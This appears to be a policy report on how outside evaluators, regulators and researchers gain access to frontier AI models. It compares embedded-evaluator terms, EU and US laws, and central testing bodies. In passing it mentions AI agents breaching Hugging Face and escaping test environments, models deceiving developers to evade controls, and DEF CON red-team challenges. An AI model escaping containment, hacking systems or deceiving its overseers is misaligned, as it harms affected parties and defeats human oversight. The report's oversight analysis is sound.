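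Most of the public criticism concerns whom the evaluators can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. She said employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Evaluators can request a document only if they know or suspect that it exists, and they would often learn of it from a conversation or a message thread.

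Apollo's staff can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. They also can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an approved employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks, and Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to this. If OpenAI does, Apollo can publish it. If OpenAI declines but the system's logs fall within Apollo's agreed access, Apollo can check them and publish its findings, subject to redaction. If OpenAI declines and the logs fall outside that access, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to attest and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

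The rule has a sensible purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But OpenAI learns from the request what Apollo has heard, and with a short list of approved employees, managers could often work out who said it. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation. According to thezvi, the stated reason was improper sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator anything awkward.

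One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled that during his last week outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access, though Altman had already promised much more. All three have reason to resent the company, but the published terms support them on this point. Transluce, which had strong reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI, wrote that its own access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access".

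OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. That may well happen, since Transluce and OpenAI already intend to carry out a longer assessment in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model. For now, as thezvi points out, none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, though such checks were one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside companies.

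The pilots look more restrictive when set beside METR's position at Anthropic. The table covers the arrangements whose terms are clearest.

| Arrangement | May see | May speak to | May publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report | The report, a draft internal review and other non-public material | Anthropic, which answered its questions | Its own review, including criticism |
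| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | Transcripts, with no queries to the main model | At least a technical contact | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions |
| METR on acceleration at Anthropic | Most of the internal data it asked for | About 15 key staff, on agreed topics | Main conclusions, with any non-public detail open to redaction |
| METR in Anthropic's third tier | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | Staff, whom Anthropic encourages to share information | Assessments without approval, after narrow redactions |
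| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed models, periods and questions | Approved employees | Two reports, after redactions and under the attestation rule |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Researchers who can provide context | Results on released models only, after redactions |

Transluce's staff may study a model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish any results about it. This is a particularly serious limitation because internal deployment was supposed to be where embedded evaluators had the most to add. If that model deceives its overseers far more often than the released ones do, the public report will not include the finding, although Transluce can say if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

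### Who controls the evaluators

In all these arrangements, the company chose the evaluator and can decide not to invite them back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have very privileged access but know, explicitly or implicitly, "that it comes at a cost".

Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, weeks after Amodei and OpenAI had endorsed editorial independence. It based the report on two unnamed people with knowledge of the talks. One person said Anthropic's position had begun to shift by 8 October, and a week later the company announced METR's terms. Anthropic said the account did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the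 right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose major redactions.

A contract that Reuters saw supports part of the evaluators' complaint. It barred an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but they cause more trouble in model evaluation because the company usually decides what counts as confidential, and that could include a model's dangerous behavior in a private test.

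Evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter in September: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. In October METR added private interviews with staff and timely publication to the list. METR's terms at Anthropic largely meet the conditions on control of findings and access. Apollo's and Transluce's terms only partly meet the condition on control, since both organisations write their own conclusions but may have to leave out the evidence.

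Money also complicates independence. METR does its risk assessments unpaid and reported in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so a company that wanted to punish it could cut off its access but not its income. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI for its pilot either, though OpenAI covers the computing costs, provides the equipment and approves each team member. Goodfire's position is less clear-cut. According to a report by The Information, relayed by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

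Accenture has the most obvious commercial interest. In September Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as a partner for embedded evaluation. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI. Anthropic presents this as an advantage, because Accenture knows how large organisations use models, and that knowledge would help with deployment questions that laboratory tests miss. But Accenture could lose business from these clients if it reported that a leading model was unsafe.

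Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets this standard depends on how much of its income comes from work involving Anthropic's models, and on who pays Faculty for the evaluations. Anthropic acknowledged in September that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Publishing the contract's terms on payment and redaction would be a good start.

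The companies have a serious case for keeping some control, because evaluators who spend months inside one developer take what they learned with them when they leave. Evaluators are also targets for theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

Reuters reports two measures under discussion to prevent leaks. The first would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would do little harm if it applied only to individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would have forced METR to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and few groups have the skills to replace it. The second would have company employees observe the evaluators as they work. This would protect secrets, but evaluators would lose private interviews,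 which matter most when employees have something to say that managers don't want to hear.

Redaction is harder to settle, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. The cause of Anthropic's acceleration is one example. A method that makes training twice as efficient would be very valuable to a competitor, and it also directly affects how soon more dangerous models will arrive. No rule based on categories of information can protect such a trade secret without also hiding the evidence of risk.

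A third party who reads the full findings can sometimes help. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can bring disputes about access or redactions to that committee. The committee can check whether a redaction protects a secret or only spares the company embarrassment. It belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI, so outsiders may not trust its reassurance much more than OpenAI's own, although Transluce describes it as independent. For METR's assessment of Anthropic, thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

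## Legal rights to access and legal duties to disclose

A subpoena can force out one report, but legislation can create standing rights and duties that don't depend on a developer's goodwill. They come in four forms:

- A *regulator's right to test* lets a public authority demand access to a model and examine it.
- A *duty to admit an auditor* makes the company bring in an outsider to check its work, usually one the company picks and pays.
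- A *duty to publish* makes the company release certain information to everyone.
- A *right of access for independent researchers* lets people with no link to the company or the regulator get data or access for studies of their own choosing.

Most laws use the first three forms and few use the fourth. The table compares four laws now in force.

| Law | Regulator may test | Company must admit an auditor | Company must publish | Researchers have a right of access |
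|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Only through a voluntary code | A summary of training data | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes | Yes, yearly | Yes | Yes, to data |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Yes | No |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | No | Yes, yearly | A summary of the audit | No |

### What Brussels can demand

The AI Act places duties on every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Articles 53 to 55 contain most of these duties, and the heaviest apply to the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these developers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and that fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

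*Article 91* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, allows the Commission to request the documents that developers have to keep and anything else it needs to judge whether they comply. The Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. *Article 92*, in the same edition, allows the AI Office to test a developer's model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

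*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for these tests. The Commission can ask for access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for the means to inspect and modify the system while it runs. This access can extend to everything the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what the testers did, so that the company cannot learn the test questions from its records. Outside experts can do the testing. When the Commission checks their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert, but the Commission makes the final decision.

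No embedded evaluator has terms as strong as these. METR's access at Anthropic is similar in depth, but Anthropic can end it.

The AI Office's known steps so far have been requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

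ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. But the Commission still did not know how many incidents had occurred or which had happened in Europe. She said that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

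### The Code of Practice

Virkkunen also said that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have external experts test them. This goes further than Article 55, which requires developers to evaluate these models but not to use outside evaluators. The requirement for external testing appears in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code is voluntary, but the Commission and the EU's AI Board have confirmed it as an adequate way to comply, according to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A developer that doesn't sign still has to satisfy Article 55 by other means.

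Under the Code, qualified external evaluators test a model for systemic risks as part of the developer's full risk assessment. The developer can skip this step if the model is similar to or safer than one it has already assessed, or if it has searched early and found no qualified evaluator. A public call open for 20 business days can count as a search. The second exception could be a loophole, because a company could offer terms that no good evaluator would accept. It would then only have to take account of the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

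Under the Code, evaluators should get "adequate" access, which includes activations, gradients and a version of the model without refusals, "as appropriate". A developer that offers only black-box queries and an evaluator who wants gradients could therefore both claim to be following the Code. Charnock and colleagues' access levels, AL1 to AL3, are meant to settle this kind of dispute.

The Code comes closer to giving researchers a right of access after a model is released. Companies that sign it have to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also have to publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. They may not train on evaluators' prompts without permission, or retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who follow rules such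 as not misusing personal data. A company can delay publication of evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days, except in rare cases, such as when publishing a finding would itself increase the risk.

These terms resemble the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed, and they are much better than a bounty that bans publication without consent. But the company still chooses the evaluators, and nobody has a right to be chosen. The protection against retaliation covers evaluators under this scheme, so a researcher who tests the public product uninvited can't rely on it.

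The Code's disclosure rules mostly benefit the regulator. Each company sends the AI Office a report on its model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report covers the versions in use, the system's instructions, how people have used the model and are expected to use it, and what access evaluators had. The company publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. The Code doesn't explicitly require usage figures broken down by task or age group, so even the AI Office could lack the data it needs to estimate a risk.

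### Data for researchers under the Digital Services Act

The EU gives independent researchers a right of access in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. The article applies to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Researchers apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which under this law include serious harm to public health. If the regulator approves the application, it orders the company to provide the data. The company then has 15 days to ask the regulator to amend the order, because it doesn't have the data or because releasing it would seriously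 endanger security or trade secrets.

This helps someone studying a chatbot only if the chatbot is part of a designated service. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* names 11 designated services, including Google Search and Bing, so AI answers within those search engines are covered. The list contains no standalone chatbot, but PPC Land does not present it as complete, so a researcher should check the Commission's register before applying.

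Article 40 covers data, so it could give researchers usage figures that they can't get under any law on AI models. It doesn't entitle anyone to weights, gradients or a version of the model without filters.

### State laws and federal proposals in the United States

California's SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. The incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A transparency report has to describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but a developer can comply by reporting that none were.

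SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its critical safety incidents are of four kinds:

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
3. loss of control of a model that results in death or injury;
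4. a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The fourth kind excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

Goyal and colleagues say the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger mandatory reporting because the definition of a reportable incident is narrow, centring on death, injury and catastrophic risk from behaviour outside an evaluation. The first and third kinds of incident require death or injury, and public accounts of the breach mention neither. The fourth kind excludes behaviour in tests, though it is debatable whether that exclusion covers OpenAI's exercise, which was about hacking rather than deception. Even if it doesn't, the breach would qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

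The EU Code has a lower threshold. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody is hurt. The limit is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for future regulation without freezing the technology. SB 53's narrow definition of an incident undermines this purpose, because near misses are much more common than catastrophes and regulators can learn a lot from them about how catastrophes might start. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law because enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. SB 53 protects whistleblowers,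 but it gives the state no power to test a model to check published claims.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published safety frameworks and on incident reports, which are due within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. This would add a duty to admit an auditor, which California and New York do not impose.

Two California bills from 2025 concern auditors. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify models, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors with rules on their conduct. Either approach could make audits more reliable, but neither would let a researcher start one. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is still a proposal in Congress, so it creates no duties. Goyal and colleagues note that federal legislation has also proposed audits for frontier AI companies.

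The White House Accord of September 2026 addresses some of the same issues through a voluntary agreement. Its signatories promised internal controls and outside auditors, but no authority can fine them for breaking it. The EU Code is also voluntary, but a company that leaves it must still comply with the AI Act. Leaving the Accord puts only a company's reputation at risk, though any state and foreign laws that already apply to the company still bind it.

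### A researcher with a medical question

Suppose a researcher at a European university suspects that a popular chatbot gives dangerous advice about combining medicines. She sends it 2,000 questions, and 40 of the answers could seriously hurt someone. To estimate the risk from this 2% failure rate, she needs to know how many people ask such questions and whether anyone has been hurt. She also wants to test the model without its filters, to find out whether the fault lies in the model or in the system around it.

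The table shows what she can ask for.

| Route | Whom she asks | What she can get | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents under SB 53 and the EU Code | Nobody | Safety frameworks and summaries, mostly about catastrophic risks | At once |
| Complaint under the AI Act | The AI Office, or a national authority | Consideration of her complaint, but no data | No fixed date for an outcome |
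| Article 40 of the Digital Services Act | A national regulator, which orders the company to comply | Data, if the chatbot is part of a designated service | After vetting and any objection |
| Evaluator scheme under the EU Code | The developer | Free access, including to a version with fewer safeguards, if the developer selects her | On the developer's timetable |

Under *Article 85* of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act can complain to the responsible authority, which must take the complaint into account. If the same company made the chatbot and the model behind it, that authority is usually the AI Office, according to *Article 75* in the European Commission's edition of the Act. Exceptions include products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, which national authorities supervise.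 A general chatbot that answers health questions may not count as a medical device, but an app sold for checking prescriptions might.

The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties to evaluate models and reduce systemic risks. So she would have to identify some other breach, and harmful medical advice isn't clearly one. She would also have to give her name, though the AI Office treats complaints confidentially. If she persuaded a national authority to take up the case, the authority could ask the AI Office to assess it, and the Office would have four months to say whether it would act.

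A company that had built a health app on the model could complain about breaches of Articles 53 to 55 through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*. The researcher could offer the company her results. But the company would have to complain openly about a supplier it depends on, and PPC Land notes that the supplier can get access to the complaint file. The AI Office also runs an anonymous channel for people with a professional connection to a developer, which would suit a worried employee but not a university researcher.

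Her application to be an evaluator could fail because of her subject. The Code's scheme is for systemic risks, and every signatory has to assess four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies also have to consider risks to public health when they look for other systemic risks. A developer could reasonably reply that bad advice about medicines is a product fault, not a systemic risk. She could argue that a 2% failure rate in a product with hundreds of millions of users is a public health problem, but she would need the usage data she is asking for to show this.

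A researcher can also write to the company, but she has no general right to an answer. OpenAI's page *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* offers a form for requesting model documentation but does not explain who is entitled to it.

If the chatbot is not part of a designated service, she therefore can't compel anyone to give her non-public information. Her test of 2,000 questions is still good evidence of the failure rate. But she can't use the law to find out how many people were exposed, and the published frameworks are unlikely to discuss her subject.

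### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Companies object first to the burden of compliance. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, criticised a draft of the Code for requiring reports every six months, arguing that these would take engineers away from safety work to write redundant documents. The final Code still requires six-monthly updates for a company's most capable models, unless a model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed or a more capable model will replace it within a month. Small companies can file shorter reports. These provisions answer much of the objection about redundant paperwork, but external testing still takes staff time and computing power.

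The submission also objected to giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access, computing budgets and engineering support on request, because this went far beyond current practice. Developers set current practice themselves, so it is a weak guide to what a law should require, and the risk of leaks is a better argument against such access.

The EU rules largely meet this concern for regulators. Experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission checks their security before appointing them. If a case leads to a fine and the company asks to see the file, other firms' secrets go only to named outside lawyers and technical experts. But the public learns little under this arrangement. If the AI Office read an unredacted report and decided not to act, outsiders could not tell whether the model was safe or the Office had missed something.

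A right of access for researchers is harder to reconcile with secrecy, because companies would have to give access to people they haven't chosen and who would want to publish. The Digital Services Act deals with this by having a regulator vet each project and letting companies object on stated grounds. The same procedure could work for usage statistics and black-box access to fixed versions of a model, but it would be much riskier for weights.

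The last objection is that mandatory audits turn into box-ticking. An auditor who depends on the company for the next contract can confirm that the company followed its procedures without finding out whether the model is dangerous. A vague standard makes this easier, as Cen and Alur explain in their criticism of Local Law 144's "statistically significant" audits.

To prevent this, the Code requires companies to tell the AI Office what access their evaluators had and to send at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If a model fails in 1 of every 100 conversations, five samples have only about a 5% chance of including a failure, while 300 would have a 95% chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it can run its own tests under Article 92. If it has enough staff, occasional surprise checks could deter careless audits without the expense of repeating every audit.

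Regulators also have to decide which models to check. ARI expects California to depend on press reports and tips, and Virkkunen has acknowledged that the European Commission sometimes does too. Independent researchers could supply better leads, but most of these laws give them no more access than the public has.

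## Central places for testing models

Researchers with no legal right of access have to ask each developer separately. For 40 research groups to test models from ten developers, they could need up to 400 agreements, but 50 would be enough if each group and developer signed one agreement with a shared body instead. Several researchers have proposed such a body, and partial versions already exist.

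A *central testing forum* is a shared body, programme or event through which many testers examine models from many developers. It can pool five things:

- access, if developers open their models to the forum and it decides who may use them;
- tests, if everyone uses the same questions and grading rules;
- testers, if it brings together people who would otherwise work alone;
- findings, if results from many tests end up in one place;
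- authority, if it can make decisions that developers have to follow.

A forum that pools findings can be useful even without power over developers, but outsiders may learn nothing new from one that pools only authority.

A public leaderboard ranks models by their scores on fixed tests, usually with the access any customer has. Researchers can't use it to answer new questions, so it isn't a forum in this sense. An incident database collects reports of past harm and doesn't provide access to models. In a market of private auditors, each auditor negotiates its own access and keeps its own tests.

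### Three proposals

In 2022 Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and two colleagues proposed a review board in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*. (A foundation model is a large, general model that companies adapt for many products.) The process would run as follows:

1. A developer announces which models researchers can apply to study and which questions it considers most important.
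2. A researcher submits a plan with the aims, the access needed and a way to manage ethical and security risks.
3. The board reviews the plan and makes a recommendation.
4. The developer makes the final decision and, if it agrees, provides the access.

Developers could accept this fairly easily, because none would have to hand over weights against its will. But a developer that didn't want anyone to study its model's advice to teenagers could still refuse every such project. The board would at least know about the refusals and could publish them if its rules allowed.

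Harrington and Vermeulen recommend that an independent intermediary run the access programme. This is the only one of their eight recommendations addressed to policymakers. In the other seven, they ask developers to improve their own schemes, having found these varied and often insufficient. The closest existing arrangement is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, under which a regulator vets researchers who want platform data. Two European watchdog groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, have used it to ask Microsoft for data on how the public uses its Copilot assistant.

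An intermediary would have to decide who counts as a researcher. EU law requires a link to a research organisation, and Harrington and Vermeulen point out that this may exclude groups that also campaign, which are more likely to study a model's social effects. It would also exclude someone like Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney suspended. They don't want any single body, such as a government institute, to do all the external research, because that would create bottlenecks and narrow the range of expertise. Their intermediary would therefore pool access but let researchers choose the tests.

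Longpre and colleagues proposed a coordinating centre in 2025 that would collect flaw reports, pass each one to every developer whose models might share the flaw, and help the developers agree on when to publish the details. The FLARE-AI form can already send reports to developers, but the centre's staff could also follow up with developers that don't reply and notice when several reports describe the same underlying problem. To do this, the centre would have to store the reports centrally, which creates a risk of theft that FLARE-AI avoids.

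### Private auditors with common levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage of the evaluation group AVERI, recommends a decentralized system in which private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, would examine the leading developers and governments would set the rules. One reason it gives for not relying mainly on governments is that most of them find it hard to hire and keep enough experts and to adapt as fast as the technology changes. The other is that private auditing keeps any one institution from having too much power over AI.

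Auditors would describe their work using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident a reader can be in the conclusions. These differ from Charnock and colleagues' levels AL1 to AL3, which specify what an evaluator of dangerous capabilities should receive.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor can detect | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Black-box queries to several versions, the model's reasoning, some internal information | Some errors by the company | Yes |
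| AAL-2 | Months or more | Grey-box access, internal documents, staff interviews, part of the training data | More errors, including in how the company is run | Expected by mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any concern | Subtle errors and some deception | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Full understanding of systems, hardware and management | Active attempts to deceive | Not yet |

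The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits.

Audits at higher levels examine more of the company, and in more depth. An audit can be right about the model it examined and still mislead if, for example, the company's main chatbot is well protected but an internal version with broader permissions is not. Readers of a report labeled AAL-1 would know that the auditor accepted a good deal of information without verifying it and may have examined only one system.

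Even with common levels, auditors still depend on their clients. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns about auditors that get most of their revenue from a few large clients, as almost any specialist AI auditor will, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. The paper recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard contracts prevent companies from choosing a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditors and developers. It also urges work on other ways to pay auditors. Some of its contributors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AVERI, which could expect to do much of the auditing, so they have a stake in the paper's preference for private auditors.

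The paper also proposes a central "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. This body would hold auditors to standards subject to final government approval, and could revoke their accreditation. It would centralize authority over auditors but leave access, tests and most findings dispersed. University researchers with their own questions would get more trustworthy reports, but would not gain access to the model.

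### A weekend at DEF CON

The best-known attempt to pool testers took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The AI Village, which runs AI events at the conference, organised it with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and the education group SeedAI. The White House supported the event, and eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, provided language models.

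Participants sat at laptops for 50 minutes and chose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, state a political falsehood or give a biased answer. They didn't know whose model they were attacking. When they thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation for grading and won points. Humane Intelligence later reported that 2,244 people took part and produced more than 17,000 conversations, roughly 15% of which succeeded.

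The report found that many successful prompts were hard to tell apart from ordinary ones. Participants often succeeded by asking for a role-play or by stating a false premise that the model accepted. This suggests that users can cause some of these failures by accident, and a small team of specialists looking for clever attacks might have missed this.

The 15% doesn't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because participants were trying to make them fail and some challenges earned more points than others. It is also a poor guide to what determined attackers could do, since they would have more than 50 minutes. If the conversations had been spread evenly over eight models and 21 challenges, each combination would have had about 100 conversations. By the rule of three, even a combination with no observed failures could have a true failure rate as high as 3%. The published results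 didn't identify which company's model did worst, so customers couldn't use them to choose between models.

The testing at DEF CON was good for finding kinds of failure but poor for measuring them. Companies agreed to let thousands of strangers test their models at once, but only for a weekend, with black-box access and with the companies' results kept anonymous.

### Shared machines for open models

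The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large open models running on shared machines so that researchers can study their internals remotely. Northeastern University leads the project with funding from the US National Science Foundation. A researcher writes a short program that specifies which activations to read or change, then sends it to NDIF. The server runs the program while the model processes the input and returns only the results the researcher asked for. Many researchers can use the same running copy of a model for different experiments.

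Testing models in a central place saves a great deal of money. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Just holding the weights would take 11 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which few university groups can afford to keep for occasional experiments.

NDIF provides the access to activations that Bucknall and Trager left out of their proposed research interface, but only for models whose weights are already public. Its design could in principle work for a closed model if the developer ran the server and refused requests that would reveal too much, though someone would have to decide which requests those are. NDIF shows that sharing the equipment is practical, but it hasn't had to persuade a company to take part.

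### Government testing institutes

The UK and US governments each set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023. Both have tested models before release, and *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers fixed safety problems the institutes had found. Both have received deeper access than most outsiders, but unlike the EU's AI Office, neither can demand it.

The British body, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is part of a government department. It publishes research and some of its test results, and has released Inspect, free software for building and running evaluations. Inspect lets anyone run the same tests, but only on models they already have access to. The institute chooses what to test and publish, within the limits of its agreements with developers, so the public sees only part of its work.

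In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its main role appeared to be much the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed testing agreements with the institute in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. CAISI had access to models from five developers, and developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements allowed testing in classified facilities. Experts from other government agencies could take part, but CAISI did not bring in testers from universities.

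The centre's position is fragile. The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that the centre had no permanent legal standing and its director, Collin Burns, was pushed out after four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about his past at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months.

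By November 2026 the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still no permanent leader. It had also stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. In August, Congress had begun asking why. Two unnamed former officials said the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead the centre to soften findings for political reasons or to please the industry, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

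Forty evaluations gave the government a good deal of evidence, but they are now of little use to anyone else because outsiders can't read the results or tell which models did badly.

### A framework nobody can read

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a second American scheme, run mainly by security agencies. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners.

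Thirty days contain about 21 working days, so a developer that gave access for the whole period would just meet the EU code's guideline of at least 20. But the tests cover only cyber capabilities. The order allows agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but gives nobody a right to see them.

Officials met their 1 August deadline for the AI framework. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Semafor then reported that officials had told a handful of companies that the framework would not be published. Some in the industry worried that other firms might stay out because they didn't know what they would be joining. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner (2026), in *The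 Many Open Questions*.

The order says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security adds that the administration couldn't lawfully have created a licensing system without a supporting statute, and the order cites none. But in practice companies may feel they have little choice. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes the events of that summer. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to.

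The Center for American Progress is a critic of the administration, and its claim that OpenAI acted partly out of fear is an inference. But OpenAI's statement establishes that the government asked for a limited launch and got it. A voluntary scheme under this kind of pressure leaves developers unsure what it requires of them, and the public without the published rules and rights of appeal that would normally come with a legal duty.

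### How the designs compare

Nobody has yet set up the first three designs in the table, so their funding is undecided.

| Design | Who gets in | Who chooses the tests | Who pays | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues' review board | Researchers whom the developer accepts on the board's advice | The researcher | Undecided | Researchers' papers |
| Harrington and Vermeulen's programme | Researchers whom an intermediary accepts | The researcher | Undecided | Researchers' papers |
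| Longpre and colleagues' flaw centre | Anyone with a flaw to report | The tester | Undecided | Flaws, usually after a delay |
| DEF CON 2023 | Conference visitors | The organisers set challenges, and participants wrote prompts | Organisers, supporters and companies | Results without company names |
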